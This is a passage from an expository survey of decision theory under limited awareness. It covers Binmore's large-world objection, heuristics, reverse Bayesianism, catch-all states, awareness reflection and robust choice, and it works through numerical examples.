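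In a large world, nobody can think through every possibility in advance. Binmore points out that no one would expect Isaac Newton to have considered whether speeds near that of light add up in the usual way. A person with limited time will examine the likely events most carefully. If an event she barely examined then happens, she would be foolish not to think again, and she may change her mind even about which of two familiar events is more likely. Bayes' rule doesn't allow for this change of mind, because it assumes that she has already done all her thinking.

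Binmore's objection does not apply to a good deal of Bayesian practice. He accepts the use of starting probabilities that have worked well on similar statistical problems, and the use of the theory in games, where the rules fix what can happen. The objection also seems not to apply to a daily commuter's estimate of the traffic.

### Lower and upper values

In *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, Binmore (2015) proposes a way to choose immediately after a surprise. The person keeps her probabilities for the events she had already considered. She gives each new event a lower and an upper value. The lower value is the total probability of the old events that guarantee it, and the upper value is the total probability of the old events that leave it possible.

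His example is a blind anthropologist from Mars at a roulette table. She has learned that the players bet on low numbers (1 to 18) or high ones (19 to 36), and she gives each a probability of 0.5. A new player then starts betting on odd and even. The event "odd and low" has a lower value of 0, because neither a low number nor a high one guarantees it, and an upper value of 0.5, because it can happen only if the number is low. "Odd" alone has a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 1.

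To get a single number, Binmore takes a weighted average,

value = (1 − α) × lower value + α × upper value,

where α is between 0 and 1. A cautious person has an α below 0.5. This would explain a common choice in an experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg. In one version an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Red has a probability of 1/3, while black has a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 2/3, so red is the better bet whenever α is below 0.5.

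Savage defended his axioms against examples like this one. But in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, Zappia uses private correspondence to show that Savage would have carefully considered a more realistic set of axioms if his critics could supply one.

Binmore himself thinks that α has to be exactly 0.5 for a rational person. Suppose the Martian will win if a fair coin lands heads. If the roulette number is odd, the first of two coins counts, and if it is even, the second one does. She has an even chance whichever coin counts, so the bet should be worth 0.5. Its lower value is 0.25, because only two heads guarantee a win, and its upper value is 0.75, because only two tails rule one out. The weighted average is 0.25 + 0.5α, which equals 0.5 only if α is 0.5. (Binmore's general formula has a slip that can produce upper values above 1, but the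 conclusion stands.)

A rational person would then have no reason to avoid the black balls. Binmore suspects that many people avoid them because they think the experimenter might be manipulating the draw. He and his colleagues found very little of this aversion when they framed the choice as a small-world problem. If he is right, people who avoid the black balls are allowing for a state that the experimenter's table leaves out.

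With α at 0.5, the four combinations of odd or even with low or high are each worth 0.25, and they add up to 1. But if the Martian distinguishes all 36 numbers, each number is also worth 0.25, and the total is 9. The values therefore depend on how finely she divides the possibilities. Joyce would not accept this in a rule of choice, but Binmore does, and he regards his rule as a stopgap until she has more experience.

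The rule works badly in the bus example. Suppose an old poster makes the woman think of strikes for the first time. A strike is possible in light or heavy traffic and neither guarantees it, so its lower value is 0, its upper value is 1, and the rule assigns it 0.5. Each combination of traffic and strike gets 0.25, and the bus is worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.75. Under the rule she should walk, which is right if the real chance of a strike is 0.2. But she would get the same answer if the real chance were 1 in 100, when the bus would be worth about 1.46. The rule would also assign 0.5 to a meteor on the road. Binmore intends the rule for someone who knows only her old probabilities, but people nearly always know something more about a new possibility, if only that they have never seen it happen.

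### Expected utility as an analogy

In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) argues that people construct their small worlds, probabilities and preferences rather than find them. Experiments had shown that people often break Savage's axioms. Many theorists thought this did not matter, since Savage was describing how people ought to choose. Shafer replies that Savage's argument for the axioms relies on assumptions that the experiments refuted.

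Shafer regards an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy. The analyst compares a decision with one a gambler faces in a pure game of chance. The comparison may or may not be convincing, and sometimes a different kind of argument is better.

The analogy is easy to check in parts. A roulette player has a complete list of results, because they are printed on the wheel. She can work out the chances from the wheel's design, and a hundred dollars is worth the same to her whether the ball lands on 7 or 8. A commuter facing traffic is in a fairly similar position. The analogy is less close for someone buying health insurance, because money may be worth more to her when she is ill. For the manufacturer with the dangerous product, the analogy was weak because of the list of results. Two people can still disagree about whether an analogy is close enough, and Shafer's view sets no threshold.

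Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, combines this view with the standard theory. He thinks that people should maximise expected utility only within a small world they construct for the decision at hand, and that their goal determines what is relevant. But having a clear goal doesn't ensure that someone's small world contains everything relevant to it. If the woman at the bus stop wants to be on time, strikes are relevant whether or not she thinks of them.

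### Probabilities without reasons

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage’s Axioms?*, imagine a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites". Someone who has never seen either word has to say how likely it is that all cydophines are abordites. She might answer 0.5, because she knows nothing either way, but she would then have to decide what to say about semi-cydophines. She could instead list four possibilities (either class contains the other, they don't overlap, or they are unrelated) and give each 0.25. Gilboa and colleagues consider it irrational to pick a number arbitrarily and insist that it is the probability.

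Their more serious case is a health official who must decide whether to give newborns a vaccine. The vaccine prevents deaths from one virus but may cause some deaths itself, and nobody knows the probabilities. Whatever she decides, she will probably have to face bereaved parents, and she could not justify her decision to them with a probability she made up.

Gilboa and colleagues think a rational person needs reasons for her beliefs as well as consistency. A man who is certain smoking is harmless can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but he isn't rational. The two demands can conflict, as moral demands do when someone wants to give money to a beggar but thinks equally poor people should get equal help. A person without good reasons for any particular probability can leave some options unranked and follow a default, such as common medical practice. Or she can prepare for the worst case, which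 violates the sure-thing principle. Gilboa and colleagues consider neither course perfectly rational, and they conclude that sometimes there is no perfectly rational choice.

This argument is weaker when every reasonable probability leads to the same choice. The European officials who approved flu vaccines in September, for instance, did not need to agree on the probability of a moderate pandemic. An arbitrary number does harm when reasonable estimates lead to different choices. In another of Gilboa and colleagues' examples, a government deciding whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons would choose differently at a probability of 20 percent than at 90 percent.

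They also find the axioms less convincing when a theorist has to construct the states. The student deciding whether to study needed states such as "would pass only if he studied". Two options with two possible results give four such states. If passing and failing are the only consequences, he must rank 2⁴ = 16 acts under Savage's theory. He can perform only two of them, so his choices can provide no evidence of how he ranks most of the 16. With three options there would be eight states and 256 acts.

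### Arguments that more detail can defeat

The computer scientist R. P. Loui treats every calculation as provisional. In his paper *Defeasible Decisions*, a man can rent an Alfa Romeo or an economy car, and his department will pay for the Alfa with probability 0.4. Counting only the expense and the pleasure of driving it, he values the Alfa at 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4. The economy car is worth 2, so he has an argument for the Alfa. He then considers how his department chairman will react. The Alfa's two values drop to 8 and −4, and its expected utility falls to 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the economy car's 2. The second argument defeats the first because it takes into account everything the first did and also the chairman's reaction.

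Loui assumes that the effects of different features on utility add up unless the person knows of an exception. An exception might be that smoking counts for −20 and cancer for −50, but the two together for −60. The person can keep adding features until he runs out of time and then act on whatever argument is still undefeated, so he doesn't have to work out in advance which features are relevant.

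Thinking about his colleagues' admiration might put the Alfa ahead again, so the argument that is ahead when time runs out may not be a good one. Loui also prefers the argument that uses more information, but Gigerenzer's main claim is that using more information can make people's judgements worse.

### Ignoring information on purpose

Gigerenzer studies heuristics, simple rules that ignore much of the available information. One of them, take-the-best, compares two options on the most reliable clue and goes on to the next clue only if the first doesn't separate them. To guess which of two cities is larger, for instance, a person might first ask whether either is a national capital. If only one is, she chooses it and ignores everything else.

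The statistical case for such rules starts from two sources of error, bias and variance. Bias is the amount by which a method's estimates are wrong on average. Variance measures how much the estimates would change if the person had seen different data. The expected squared error of an estimate is its bias squared plus its variance, so a method that is slightly wrong on average can do better if its estimates vary much less.

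Suppose the woman at the bus stop wants to estimate the average delay on rainy days. The true average is 12 minutes on rainy days and 10 on dry ones, and delays vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 6 minutes. She has records for four rainy days and four dry days. She can average only the four rainy days, or ignore the weather and average all eight.

| Method | Bias squared | Variance | Expected squared error |
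|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy days only | 0 | 36/4 = 9 | 9 |
| All eight days | 1 | 36/8 = 4.5 | 5.5 |

She does better by ignoring the weather, even though it affects the bus. This advantage disappears once she has more than 18 days of each kind, or if the weather has a larger effect. If the true averages differed by 8 minutes, the bias squared would be 16, and ignoring the weather would give an error of 20.5, compared with 9 for taking it into account.

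Leung (2026), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, finds a similar advantage for someone who has unlimited data but very little memory. In one of his examples, three states are equally likely. In each period the learner guesses which one is true, scores 1 if she is right (though she doesn't see the score), and then receives one of three signals. Each signal supports one state, and the signal for the true state is k times as likely as either of the others. With perfect memory she would eventually be right every time. But this learner's memory has only three settings, and she can remember only which one it is in.

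She could use one setting for each state and always guess the state that the latest signal supported. She is right whenever that signal was right, which is k/(k + 2) of the time. Or she could ignore the third state and use her three settings as a scale from "state 1" through "unsure" to "state 2". She moves one step at a time and seldom leaves either end. Getting from one end to the other takes two steps, and each is k times as likely in the right direction as in the wrong one. If state 1 or 2 is true, she therefore spends k² times as long at the right end as at the wrong one. She is never right in state 3, so overall she is right ⅔ × k²/(k² + 1) of the time.

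With k = 2, ignoring a state scores 0.53, compared with 0.50 for tracking all three. With k = 4, the scores are 0.63 and 0.67 respectively. The two methods are equally good at k = 3, so ignoring a state is better when the signals are weak.

Leung proves more generally that ignoring states can be the best policy when memory is small compared with the number of states, but never when memory is large enough. States are good candidates for ignoring if they are improbable, matter little, or are hard to distinguish from another state. Ignoring a state can also make a mistake permanent. For example, someone who ignores the possibility that his own ability is low will keep blaming his teammate, however badly the team does.

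Leung's model also excludes options that are fairly good in several states but best in none. A doctor who can't tell two infections apart may not need to ignore either if one antibiotic works reasonably well against both.

### The theory or its inputs?

Leung's learner chooses her method before the first signal by comparing the expected score of every method she could use, so these results do not show that people should stop maximising expected utility. She knows about the third state and has calculated that she will do better by ignoring it, whereas the woman who has never thought of a strike has made no such calculation.

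A Bayesian can treat the bus delays in a similar way. She can start with the average of all eight days and add a fraction w of half the difference between the rainy and dry averages. Ignoring the weather means setting w to 0, and using only rainy days means setting it to 1. If she expects rain to move the average by about a minute in either direction, the best w is 1/(1 + 4.5), or about 0.18. Her expected squared error is then 5.32, slightly below the 5.5 from ignoring the weather. If she expects a shift of about 6 minutes, the best w is 0.89 and her expected squared error is 8.5.

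So the fault lies in the inputs, but it still matters. The simple rule comes close to the best Bayesian calculation and easily beats one with poor starting assumptions. A person who has no idea which assumptions are good may reasonably prefer the simple rule. But she can't be sure the rule is safe without knowing roughly how much the weather matters, and a Bayesian who knew that could have chosen a good w.

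Heuristics don't remove the need to select features either. Take-the-best requires a list of clues and a ranking of their reliability, and somebody has to supply both. Another rule that Gigerenzer defends is to divide money equally among the available investments, which leaves the selection to whoever decides which investments to offer. If a pension plan offers one bond fund and one share fund, a saver who follows this rule puts half her money in shares. If the plan splits the share fund into three similar ones, she puts three-quarters in shares.

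Savage had an answer to the complaint that nobody can list every possibility. *G.A. Barnard's 101st Birthday* (2016) reproduces an exchange in which the statistician George Barnard asked him whether a complete list of hypotheses was important. Savage replied that anyone can complete a list by adding "something else". He thought its probability was usually "definitely very small", but admitted that people would have only a vague idea of how likely a given observation would be if "something else" were true. Giving "something else" a very small probability wouldn't have helped the woman at the bus stop, because the strike alone had a probability of 0.2.

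Experiments could settle part of the dispute. Researchers could give the same limited data to people using simple rules and to people calculating expected utilities, have both groups choose before the results are known, and compare how their choices turn out. Some cases would have to leave something important off the list, because contests with a fixed set of clues don't test for that. If careful Bayesians kept doing worse even when they could draw on experience with similar problems, the critics would have a much stronger case.

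Unusual decisions are harder to test because they don't repeat. But researchers can collect people's probabilities for many unrelated questions, such as Gilboa and colleagues' example of which party will hold the American presidency in six years. If the events that people consider 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, and those they consider 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time, their probabilities are informative, even if they can't give good reasons for them.

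## Theorists of limited awareness: reasoning about possibilities not yet thought of

Researchers can score a person's probabilities only on questions that somebody has thought to ask. The woman at the bus stop could be an excellent judge of traffic and still never have considered a strike. Economists and computer scientists call this condition limited awareness and have studied it since the late 1980s. Philosophers began studying it more recently. They all ask how she should revise her probabilities once she thinks of the strike, and whether she could have allowed for it beforehand.

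Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her present decision without collecting more evidence or thinking further. By this definition, early industrialists were unaware that their factories might warm the planet, because the idea was beyond the science of their day. Someone who knows what a strike is can also be unaware of the possibility of one on a hurried morning. Steele and Stefánsson treat these cases alike because both affect the decision in the same way.

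### Adding a column or splitting one

Steele and Stefánsson's main example is a tenant who is thinking of buying an apartment because her rent may go up. Her table has two states: the rent rises, or it stays the same or falls. Then she realises that her landlord might sell, which would leave her without a home. She needs a new column, because neither of the old ones covers a sale. They call this awareness growth by expansion, and it undoes an omission. Later she hears that interest rates may rise, which would make a mortgage more expensive. She has to split every column in two, one for higher rates and one for rates that stay the same or fall. This is awareness growth by refinement, and it undoes a coarsening.

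The best-known theory of how her probabilities should change comes from the economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. Each of their states specifies how every option would turn out, like the student's "would pass only if he studied", so two options with two possible consequences give four states. If she discovers a third consequence, such as a new kind of mishap, the set of states expands to 3² = 9, which adds five columns to the table. If she instead discovers a third option, such as a taxi, the states are refined, with each of the original four splitting in two according to how the new option would turn out.

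### Keeping the old ratios

Suppose someone gives three states the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. She then thinks of a fourth, which she considers inconsistent with the other three, and gives it 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the old states, so under Karni and Vierø's rule she multiplies each old probability by 0.8, which gives 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. The first state is still five-thirds as likely as the second.

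They call the rule reverse Bayesianism because it runs Bayes' rule backwards. If she later learned that the fourth state was false, she would apply Bayes' rule by dividing the other three probabilities by 0.8, which would return them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. She maximises expected utility before and after the discovery, and the discovery doesn't change how she ranks lotteries with known odds. Their main further assumption is that her preference between two acts stays the same if both acts give the same result in all the new states. For example, at the start she is indifferent between a ticket worth 3 units of utility in the first state and a ticket worth 5 in the second, because 0.5 × 3 = 0.3 × 5. Both tickets pay nothing in the fourth state, so she must remain indifferent after thinking of that state. This is possible only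 if the first two probabilities are still in the ratio 5 to 3.

The theorem doesn't determine the probability of the new state. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine a person's initial probabilities either. The comparison is fair, but the decision can depend on the new state's probability. Suppose the woman at the bus stop gives a strike probability s and, as the rule requires, keeps light and heavy traffic equally likely. The bus is then worth 1.5 × (1 − s) − 3 × s = 1.5 − 4.5s. Walking is worth 1, so she should walk if s is above one-ninth.

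### When the new possibility favours an old one

Steele and Stefánsson think the rule fails whenever the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. In one example, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. Suppose he gives probability 0.7 to an affair, 0.2 to warm friendship and 0.1 to mere acquaintance. Someone then suggests that the two might be planning a surprise party for his birthday. He gives this a probability of 0.4, and he is sure that people who plan such a party together are warm friends. The probability of an affair falls to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and that of warm friendship rises to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.52, so an affair goes from being three and a half times as likely as warm friendship to being less likely.

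A defender of the rule can answer this example by applying the rule to more detailed states. "An affair and no party" has probability 0.42, "friends and no party" 0.12, and "acquaintances and no party" 0.06. These are still in the ratio 7 to 2 to 1. Karni and Vierø's theorem is about complete states that exclude one another, so the surprise party example doesn't contradict it.

Steele and Stefánsson quote an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani that is harder to answer. Someone is about to toss a fair British ten-pence coin. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Suppose you give Stonehenge a probability of 0.1.

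| | Heads | Lion | Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.5 | not considered |
| After, keeping the old ratio | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| After, for a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The middle row must be wrong, because a new picture on one side of a coin can't make the other side less likely to land face up. One of Karni and Vierø's assumptions is at fault. It requires you to stay indifferent between a bet on heads and a bet on the lion, as you were before you heard about Stonehenge, because both bets lose if Stonehenge comes up. But anyone who knows that the coin is fair would now rather bet on heads.

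The trouble arises because all of Stonehenge's probability comes from the lion and none from heads. Calling your second state "tails" would have been coarsening, and you could divide its 0.5 between the two pictures, whereas calling it "lion" would have omitted a possibility. You thought the two words meant the same thing, so you had no reason to care which one you used.

Steele and Stefánsson's last example is a pure refinement. A cinema is about to show a foreign film, and someone thinks a thriller and a comedy are equally likely. She then realises that her enjoyment will also depend on how difficult the language is. She knows that the owner has simple tastes, so she gives simple language a probability of 0.8. She associates simple language with thrillers, so she gives a thriller a probability of 0.6 if the language is simple and 0.3 if it is difficult. A thriller now has probability 0.8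 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. Splitting the old states has changed their probabilities, although she has learned nothing new about the cinema.

Defenders of reverse Bayesianism have several replies:

- The old statements change their meaning when awareness grows, so "she is having an affair" is a different claim once a party is possible. Steele and Stefánsson consider this an ad hoc rescue that makes the rule much less interesting.
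- The person's earlier probabilities were flawed, because she had overlooked evidence she already possessed. Steele and Stefánsson agree, but they point out that she found the flaw by becoming more aware, and they see no reason to preserve the ratios of a flawed set of probabilities.
- The change has two stages. She first adds the possibility and keeps the old ratios, and then she learns something that alters them. Steele and Stefánsson object that this second stage would be "odd" and spontaneous, since nothing happens to prompt it.

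Their objection to the two-stage reply is convincing for the film, where she knew about the owner's tastes all along. It is weaker for the party, because the friend who suggests one may know something about it, which makes the suggestion evidence as well as a new idea. A poster that makes a commuter think of strikes is also evidence of a strike. Few possibilities occur to people without a prompt, and a person has to judge what the prompt is evidence of as well as what the possibility would mean.

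Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule fixes what should stay the same when awareness grows. They offer a condition under which the probabilities of two old possibilities keep their ratio. The new possibility must not favour one over the other, and both must keep their old probabilities on the assumption that nothing new is true. They acknowledge that the result follows from the condition by logic alone, but the condition gives a person something to check. The tenant's new worry that her landlord might sell has no bearing on whether her next neighbours will be noisy or quiet, so the ratio of those two probabilities can stay the same.

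### Savage's theorem with changing awareness

*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) extends Savage's theory to a person whose lists of states and consequences both change from one situation to another. Either list may be incomplete or too coarse. In Dietrich's example, a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island may fail to think of a tsunami at all, or may think of one without asking which coast it would hit.

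Dietrich proves that a person who satisfies six axioms maximises expected utility in every situation and revises her probabilities and utilities by three rules when her awareness changes. If her awareness never changes, his axioms reduce to Savage's.

One of the rules preserves the ratios between the probabilities of states that appear on both lists, as Karni and Vierø's does. Another requires that some probabilities never change, such as those of a known game of chance. The remaining rule allows the utilities of old consequences, which Karni and Vierø left unchanged, to change, but only through a new zero point and unit. Utilities of 0, 1 and 3 could become 10, 12 and 16, because the middle one is still a third of the way from the lowest to the highest, but not 10, 15 and 16. Dietrich shows that no choice of scale will always remove these changes.

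In Dietrich's model, as in Ahn and Ergin's, a person's probability for the same event can depend on how she describes it. She might give "war" a higher probability than she would if she described it by which country starts it. Dietrich defines a stricter rule that excludes this, but his theorem doesn't require it.

In the ten-pence coin example, the probabilities you may adopt depend on how your old state "tails" is described. If it already included Stonehenge, only heads is on both lists, so the ratio rule has no ratio to preserve and you may move to probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If it included only the lion, heads and lion are on both lists and must stay equally probable. Dietrich lets an observer decide which concepts to attribute to a person, but nothing you did before hearing of Stonehenge would help the observer decide.

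### A column for everything else

So far the person has revised her table after thinking of something new. A catch-all state, such as Savage's "something else", would let her make some allowance in advance for possibilities she hasn't thought of. The philosopher Chloé de Canson has argued that a rational person always gives such a state some probability.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can form an idea of all the other ways the world might be. They also point out that many people don't suspect that they are missing anything, and a theory shouldn't add a column to these people's decision tables that they have never considered. They therefore use a narrower catch-all, which stands for whatever the person suspects she has left out. They see this as an extreme case of a familiar way of thinking. For example, a cyclist may decide to drive to work in case of "some unusual road incident"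 without listing specific incidents such as collisions and swooping magpies.

Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried this on the necessary scale, and even its advocates say that most of its side effects are unknown. A policymaker might prefer to go ahead in every state she can describe and still decide against it. This is consistent with maximising expected utility if the catch-all is probable enough and bad enough. But she needs some basis for assigning it a probability and a utility.

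### How likely is a surprise?

Past surprises are the obvious guide to the probability that a person has missed a possibility. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she should expect to have missed something when her situation resembles ones where she did so before, especially if it is new to her or very complicated.

Huttegger (2017), in *Large Worlds*, studies ways of learning that don't require a fixed list of categories at the start. The standard rule of this kind gives the chance that the next observation will be of a new type as

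θ / (n + θ),

where n is the number of observations so far and θ is a positive number that measures how much novelty the person expects. A type she has already seen k times has a chance of k / (n + θ).

An urn at first contains only a black ball of weight θ. If we draw the black ball, we put it back with a ball of a new colour and weight 1, and if we draw a coloured ball, we put it back with another just like it. After n draws the coloured balls weigh n in total, so the chance of drawing black is θ / (n + θ). With θ = 1, a commuter who has made 99 trips assigns a 1 in 100 chance to the next one going in a way she has never seen. With θ = 10, the chance is 10/109, or about 9 percent.

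This rule agrees with reverse Bayesianism. If traffic has caused six delays and breakdowns have caused three, traffic is twice as likely as a breakdown, and it is still twice as likely after the first strike.

For a given θ, the chance of a new type after 100 trips is the same whether she has seen two types or forty, so she has to take her record into account when she chooses θ. With θ = 1 she should expect about five types in the first 100 trips, and with θ = 10 about 24, and she can compare these figures with the number she has seen. She also has to assume that the trips are similar enough for their order not to matter, which is reasonable for a daily bus ride. But for the first attempt to cool the planet, n is zero, and the formula gives a new type a probability of 1 because the first observation is always of a new type. The policymaker would have to use a wider class of events, such as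 earlier large technologies, and different classes would give her different answers.

With a fixed θ, the chance of a surprise also falls with every observation, even a surprising one. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, think a discovery can instead raise that chance. Mapping the earth left explorers with fewer regions to find. But discovering the structure of DNA answered some questions and raised so many others that biologists could reasonably feel more ignorant than before.

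Their theory allows for both reactions. Suppose two known states have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and the catch-all has 0.2. A person then discovers a new state and gives it 0.1. If she thinks less now remains unknown, she can take the 0.1 from the catch-all and leave the known states unchanged. If she thinks as much remains unknown as before, the catch-all stays at 0.2 and the two old states must share 0.7. If they keep the same ratio, they fall to about 0.44 and 0.26.

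### How good or bad would it be?

Karni and Vierø's theory also assigns a utility to the unknown, which they add to the list of consequences as "none of the above." An economist can infer this utility from a person's choices among promises that apply only if something new turns up. The promises have to be conditional because nobody could deliver "none of the above" if nothing new turned up.

They illustrate the theory with two medicines for the same condition. The old one has been in use for years without side effects. The new one did better in tests, but it may have long-term effects that nobody has imagined. Suppose success is worth 10 and failure 0, and the old medicine works for 60 percent of patients whatever the new one does. The old medicine is then worth 6 in every column.

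| | New medicine works (0.7) | New medicine fails (0.2) | Something unforeseen (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the new medicine | 10 | 0 | −20 | 5 |
| Take the old medicine | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With these figures the patient should take the old medicine. If she deleted the catch-all column and kept the ratio of the other two, the new medicine would score about 7.8 and she should take that instead.

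Karni and Vierø point out that an observer could detect this kind of reasoning. The patient would rather bet on the new medicine working than on the old one, yet she takes the old one. Her behaviour would be inconsistent if success and failure were the only consequences she had in mind.

She may not be able to say why the unknown should be worth −20 rather than −5, but she can work out how bad it would have to be to change her choice. At a probability of 0.1, the old medicine is better if the unforeseen effect is worth less than −10. At 0.01, the effect would have to be worth less than −170. She may find it easier to judge whether an effect that bad is plausible than to assign it an exact value. Some advocates of robust choice look for bounds on the catch-all for the same reason.

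Karni and Vierø interpret the utility of the unknown as an attitude, such as fear or excitement. Steele and Stefánsson think a person can usually do better than consult her feelings. If the unforeseen results of big technological changes have mostly been harmful, that is a reason to give the catch-all a low value. Similarly, a patient could look up what happened with earlier medicines.

Records help less in estimating the utility of a surprise than its probability, because a few extreme cases can dominate the average. Suppose 99 surprises in 100 are worth −5 and the other is worth −1,000. The average is about −15, and the patient should take the old medicine. But a record of 30 surprises has a 74 percent chance of including none worth −1,000, in which case she would estimate the average at −5 and take the new medicine.

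A single utility for the unknown is also too simple because, as Vierø (2022) observes in *Lost in objective translation*, people expect different surprises from different actions. Many people feared unknown side effects from Covid vaccines, but drug companies have reason to hope for some surprises. Sildenafil was in trials for high blood pressure in the lungs when an unexpected side effect led to its main use, as Viagra.

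Vierø therefore lets the person distinguish several unknowns, such as "something good" and "something terrible". With two options and two known consequences, a single unknown gives 3² = 9 states, while two unknowns, one good and one bad, give 4² = 16. An outsider can verify that something new has happened, but not whether it is what the person had in mind when fearing "something terrible", so nobody can write a contract or settle a bet that depends on this. Vierø gives conditions under which an economist can still describe the person as maximising expected utility, with different attitudes to different unknowns. An economist who assumed only one unknown would find some sensible people irrational. In the table of medicines, Vierø's proposal lets the last column hold a different guess about the unknown for each option.

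### Deferring to a more aware self

The philosopher Laurie Paul doubts that people can make some major choices rationally. She argues that someone who has never had a child can't know what having one would be like for her, and so can't give it a value. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, agree that parenthood can reveal possibilities the person had no idea of, such as a kind of tiredness that still lets her function reasonably well. But they deny that this prevents her from choosing rationally.

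They suggest that she imagine someone exactly like herself, except more aware, and ask how that person would value the unknown part of parenthood. If she isn't sure, she can average over the answers she considers possible:

value now = Σ P(future valuation) × value under that valuation.

If she thinks her more aware self would value it at 20 with probability 0.5, at 0 with probability 0.3 and at −30 with probability 0.2, she should value it at 10 + 0 − 6 = 4 now. The formula assumes that only her awareness and the values that depend on it will change. It also assumes that she expects the probabilities of the events in her table to stay the same and doesn't mind which of the possible valuations she ends up with.

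Steele and Stefánsson apply the same principle to probabilities and call it Awareness Reflection. Suppose someone deciding whether to go to the beach gives probability 0.4 to sun, 0.4 to cloud, and 0.2 to some kind of weather she hasn't thought of, which is in fact mist. She can't predict that she will think of mist. But if she expected that thinking of the missing weather would, on average, make her more confident of sun, she should already be more confident of it.

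A bookmaker could take advantage of her if she broke this rule. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.5 chance that, once she is more aware, she will put the probability of sun at 0.4. Yet she believes now that sun would have a probability of 0.6 in that case. The bookmaker sells her three tickets at prices she considers fair:

- one that pays 1 if she comes to hold the 0.4 view and it is sunny, for 0.30;
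- one that pays 0.60 if she doesn't come to hold that view, for 0.30;
- one that pays 0.20 if she does, for 0.10.

She has paid 0.70. If she doesn't come to hold the view, she collects 0.60. If she does, she collects 0.20, and the bookmaker buys back her first ticket for 0.40, a price she now considers fair. She receives 0.60 either way, so she is sure to lose 0.10.

Awareness Reflection is less demanding than reverse Bayesianism. An agent who now assigns probability 0.4 to sun and 0.4 to cloud may expect to end up with either 0.6 for sun and 0.2 for cloud or the reverse, with equal probability. Her expected future probabilities match her current ones, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection, although she is certain that the ratio of sun to cloud will change, which reverse Bayesianism forbids.

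The principle makes her present numbers consistent with her forecasts of her later ones, but it doesn't provide a way to make those forecasts. To predict how she would value the unknown part of parenthood if she were more aware of it, she needs the same evidence she would need to value it now, such as other parents' accounts of what surprised them. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that the principle may rarely apply, since she must have some idea of her future views and expect no other change that would make her a worse judge. Having a child could easily change her in other ways.

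### Whether a commitment should survive a new idea

If a person should defer to her more aware self, she has little reason to restrict that self's options. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who wants to go to the beach but predicts that she would rather stay at home once she has thought of a kind of weather she is now overlooking. She would be willing to pay now to remove the option of staying at home. They think this is irrational, because she would be paying to act on less information.

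A commitment can be worth more when other people respond to it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* examines such a case because advanced AI systems might rush into commitments before they have thought of everything relevant. Its example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Alice's opponent moves first but can predict exactly how she will respond. She gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. If she is committed to driving straight whatever he does, he will foresee that driving straight would cause a crash, and he will swerve. If she plans to swerve when he drives straight, he will drive straight. She therefore commits to driving straight.

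Her opponent drives straight on anyway. It occurs to Alice for the first time that some drivers are reckless and never swerve. Suppose she decides that she should have given this a probability of 0.3 at the start. Her commitment then had an expected value of 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3, while a plan to swerve would have had an expected value of −1. A closed-minded agent would keep the commitment, while an open-minded one would swerve, because that is the plan she should have chosen at the start.

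Open-mindedness can make Alice exploitable. An ordinary opponent who knows that she will reconsider can drive straight ahead to make her think of reckless drivers. She then swerves and gets −1, whereas she would have got 0 if she had been closed-minded. The Center on Long-Term Risk shows that an agent can't always both follow the best plan by her new probabilities and be safe from this kind of exploitation. It also considers a compromise where she reconsiders only when nobody could exploit her for it. In this game, Alice would then keep her commitment and crash into every reckless driver.

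The Center on Long-Term Risk prefers the open-minded policy, which is the better choice on Alice's numbers. With it, she does 1 worse against ordinary opponents, who have a probability of 0.7, and 9 better against reckless ones, who have a probability of 0.3. The average loss is 0.7 and the average gain is 2.7. But the result depends on the probability she gives to a possibility she has only just thought of, which reverse Bayesianism does not determine. If she decided that reckless drivers should have had a probability of 0.05, the commitment would have been worth −0.5, and she should keep it.

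## Robust choice: using a model one expects to be wrong

Alice's decision in the game of Chicken depended on whether the probability of reckless drivers was 0.3 or 0.05, and she had no good way to tell which was right. Advocates of robust choice expect to get such numbers wrong. They keep the simple model but look for an option that will still do tolerably well if the model is somewhat inaccurate.

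### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Suppose someone can take a safe option worth 8, or a gamble worth 10 if she wins and 0 if she loses. Her model gives her a 0.9 chance of winning, so the gamble has an expected utility of 9.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, the economists Hansen and Sargent separate three kinds of uncertainty. Risk means knowing the probabilities but not the outcome, and she faces it even if 0.9 is exactly right. Ambiguity means not knowing how much weight to give to rival models, such as one that puts her chance at 0.9 and another at 0.85. Misspecification means that a model's probabilities are wrong in ways she doesn't know. Her true chance might be 0.7, or it might change from day to day, and none of her models allows for either.

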